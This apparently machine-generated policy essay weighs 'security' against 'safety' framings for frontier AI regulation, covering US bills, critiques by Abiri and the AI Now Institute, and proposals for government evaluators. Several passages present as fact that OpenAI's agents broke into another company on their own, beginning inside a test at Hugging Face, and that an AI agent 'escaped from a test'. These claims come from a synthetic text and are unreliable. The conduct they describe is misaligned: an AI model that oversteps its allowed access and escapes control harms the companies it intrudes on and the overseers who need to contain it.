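One argument for a security framing is that it lasts longer politically. Biden's order on safe AI lasted less than 15 months, while the testing institute inside NIST survived with a list of security tasks. Security bills also attract support from both parties. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would make some pre-release reviews mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

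But safety bills also attract both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds Democratic and Republican support for requiring frontier developers to follow a risk framework. The law firm also expects the new Democratic majorities to press for civil rights and workers' welfare. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts those majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress will therefore test whether a security framing lasts or depended on which party was in power.

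Britain's institute received another £120 million under its security name. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also has mostly security duties but still gets $10 million a year from Congress. The security framing may help a minister who already wants to spend money, but it has not been enough to persuade Congress to spend more.

**Secret knowledge.** Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is the best of the four arguments, because some tests do require secret information. But it is a better argument for giving testers access to secrets, which CAISI's testers already have, than for putting a spy agency in charge. Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security* offers another arrangement, in which a private affiliate of the Center for AI Safety would combine findings that companies cannot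 legally share with one another and would explain them to officials.

ORF Middle East, a research institute, argues that governments can act faster on security than on safety because they can enforce existing cybersecurity and data protection rules, whereas safety rules can take years of consultation, as the EU's AI Act did. The Commerce Department used an existing power quickly when it blocked Mythos.

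A more drastic proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a gap in the bill, which covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so a bill written in a hurry after that incident might not have applied to it.

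### What a security framing may leave out

Critics say that governments focused on adversaries neglect everyone else. The privacy group EPIC makes this case about Trump's June memorandum to the national security agencies in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Biden's earlier memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that the new memorandum has no such framework, and that one passage refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States.

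These losses are real, but they are weak evidence against a security framing in general. The two memoranda differ because the two presidents wanted different policies. Biden's memorandum was also a national security document, written for many of the same agencies, and it protected rights in some detail.

Leicht's objection about public scrutiny is harder to answer. If officials classify what a model can do, they can dismiss any critic as uninformed. They can also take decisions about acceptable risk out of public debate by calling them matters of national security. Leicht warns that the change would be hard to reverse, since classified information stays classified, contractors defend their contracts and the Pentagon keeps its budget. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum after about 20 months, so the written policy can change, but contracts and classified files are likely to last longer.

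Leicht also expects a security framing to leave other countries with less access to the best models, which could itself cause instability. ORF Middle East sees a related harm to trade and gives calls to ban DeepSeek's R1 model as an example. Users can run R1 on their own computers without sending their data abroad, so a total ban on security grounds may also protect Western companies from a cheaper rival.

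*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments could protect their national security through domestic regulation, an international AI agency, an agreement on secure chips, and a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. It accepts that countries will not adopt all of these at once. The proposal answers the charge that a security framing shuts out partners by showing that a security argument can lead to broad cooperation, although the joint project would still be for allies only.

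### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the idea that a country becomes more secure by removing safety rules so that its companies can move faster. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

Abiri thinks a lead in AI won't last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication and researchers who change jobs.

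A supporter of racing could reply that Chatbot Arena is a poor guide to hacking ability because it measures which answers people prefer. In CAISI's 2026 tests, DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier, and the gap on one hacking exercise was still large. Eight months may be enough for banks and power companies to repair their software before attackers get an equally good model. Abiri himself accepts that a short lead could be worth having if it let a country secure its critical infrastructure. But an eight-month lead is far short of the permanent dominance that politicians promise.

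Abiri answers the claim that rules slow companies down enough to matter by arguing that good rules can speed things up. Britain's financial regulator cut approval times by 40% for firms in its "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set deadlines and funded reviewers.

His evidence on AI is weaker. One survey that he presents as early data on AI rules is about investors in "digital assets", a term that usually means cryptocurrencies. To show that Chinese companies also face rules, he reports that China's security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. That is a long delay if the American lead is only eight months. Abiri says that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, so the delay may have been due to an unprepared regulator. The drug example supports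 this explanation and suggests that a government that wants quick reviews has to fund them.

Abiri argues that racing to develop advanced AI first makes a country less safe at every stage. In his account, weak rules make cyber-attacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually leave people unable to control the most advanced systems. He argues that because rivals soon catch up, every country ends up with the same dangerous tools and fewer protections.

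The usual reply is that strength deters attack. According to Abiri, a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security claimed that an early lead in AI would keep growing. Deterrence could work against a government that fears retaliation, but it offers little protection against a criminal nobody can identify and none against a company's own AI agent that has escaped from a test. His third argument is therefore his strongest, and the events of 2026 support it.

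However, Abiri is criticising the race, not security as such. He wants stronger regulation because he thinks AI threatens national security. Gottheimer's bill uses a security argument to make reviews compulsory, so it is much closer to Abiri's position than to the one he attacks.

### "Safety Co-Option" and the AI Now Institute

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the American research group AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the AI industry has stripped the word "safety" of its engineering meaning, and that this endangers soldiers as well as civilians.

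Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that technologists should measure a risk but that society should decide how much of it to accept. He suggested, for example, an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which engineers could then check a design against. Khlaaf and Myers West object that no democratic body has set such a limit for AI, so companies set their own limits and justify them by pointing to a race with China.

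Safety engineers also use numerical targets for equipment such as emergency shut-off systems. If the equipment fails with probability *p* when someone needs it, it reduces the risk by a factor of

R = 1 ÷ p

The second-highest standard level requires *p* to be between 0.01% and 0.1%, so R is between 1,000 and 10,000. An engineer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below 0.1%, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An AI company's promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" contains no number that anyone could test this way.

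Khlaaf and Myers West apply the same criticism to government testing. Regulators certify a particular aircraft for particular conditions, but AI testers often measure general abilities. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a good score on general tasks is weak evidence that a model can safely choose military targets. They criticise both a Pentagon task force and Britain's AI Security Institute for this approach. They also think that commercial models give enemies new ways into military systems, so adopting them hurriedly could make a country less secure.

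The best reply is that ability tests have a different purpose. British testers measure whether a model can attack a company network to find out what a criminal could do with it. They are not certifying the model for the army, and their institute said from the start that it would not certify anything as safe. The 3,000 trials would also reveal little about an attacker, who would look for the one input the engineer had not tried.

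The paper's treatment of AI systems that act against instructions has held up less well. Khlaaf and Myers West call such concerns speculative, but a year later OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to. That incident shows that testers need to study what models do on their own, though it doesn't prove the warnings about human extinction. It also doesn't affect the paper's point about military use, because an army that buys a model still needs to know whether it works in that job.

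Khlaaf and Myers West want the armed forces to keep their traditional standards, which they consider stricter than the industry's, so their criticism should not be read as opposition to security work. Khlaaf (2025) took a similar position when Britain renamed its institute. She welcomed signs that it would examine the risks of using frontier models in defence, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

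In Britain, complete independence from industry would leave the institute testing only models that anyone can buy or download, because it has no legal right to see unreleased ones and depends on companies' cooperation. Parliament could fix this by giving it a right of access. As for superficial approval, the institute has no power to approve models, and it has reported breaking the safeguards of every model it tested. A defence ministry could still treat a favourable report as permission, which is the misuse Khlaaf fears.

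### Ways to combine safety and security

Several proposals would keep a public, civilian tester while giving it some of the advantages of a security agency. Others would divide the work.

| Proposal | Division of work | Money | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian evaluator with a secret section | Commerce runs all the tests and warns the White House directly | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | Tests come closer to politics |
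| Outside assessors | Research centres check the NSA's work; NIST publishes criteria for trusted partners | No estimate; the centres already have defence contracts | A longer review |
| Compulsory joint review | Commerce writes the rules; the NSA tests | No public estimate | Up to 60 days' delay for each new model |
| Separate bodies for safety and security | One handles faults, the other attacks | Britain's October 2026 Budget gave £120 million to its institute and £110 million to security bodies | Disputes and gaps when nobody knows the cause |

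The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI into a civilian evaluator with 80 to 150 technical staff, who would test models for weapons capabilities, deception and power-seeking and also research alignment. Its director would advise the president and the National Security Council. Such a body could tell the public that a model gives real help with a pathogen, while keeping the prompts in a classified annex open only to people with clearances.

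Most of the difficulty is in protecting the models. The federation thinks 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, a tiny fraction of the number used for training. But the building would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments, because some tests require a full copy of the model. The whole plan would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion over five years. That may be affordable, since the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

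A line to the president would help in an emergency but would also make it easier for the White House to suppress an awkward result. A law could reduce that danger by requiring the center to publish a summary of every test, with secret details removed, within a fixed time.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors is cheaper and more modest. It would leave the final decision with cleared agencies, following the government's existing procedure for approving cloud services, and would not widen the range of risks that the NSA tests for.

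Gottheimer's bill would also leave bias out of its review, and possibly a model's tendency to act without instructions. The NSA would check whether a model could help with hacking or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days and could take 30 more. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default.

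Separate bodies for safety and security would work well when the cause of an incident is obvious, as with a biased benefits system or stolen model weights, but poorly in a case like Hugging Face, where the victim mistook an accident for an attack. Qi and colleagues warned in 2024 about responsibilities that fall between safety and security. The simplest remedy is probably a rule that whichever body hears of an incident first must respond and inform the other at once. The two could then decide who leads once the cause is known.

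The United States may be moving towards separate bodies without having chosen to. The June order gives the NSA a role in testing for hacking, while the September accord calls for companies to hire private auditors to check whether models behave as intended. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that this leaves the mission of government evaluators unclear.
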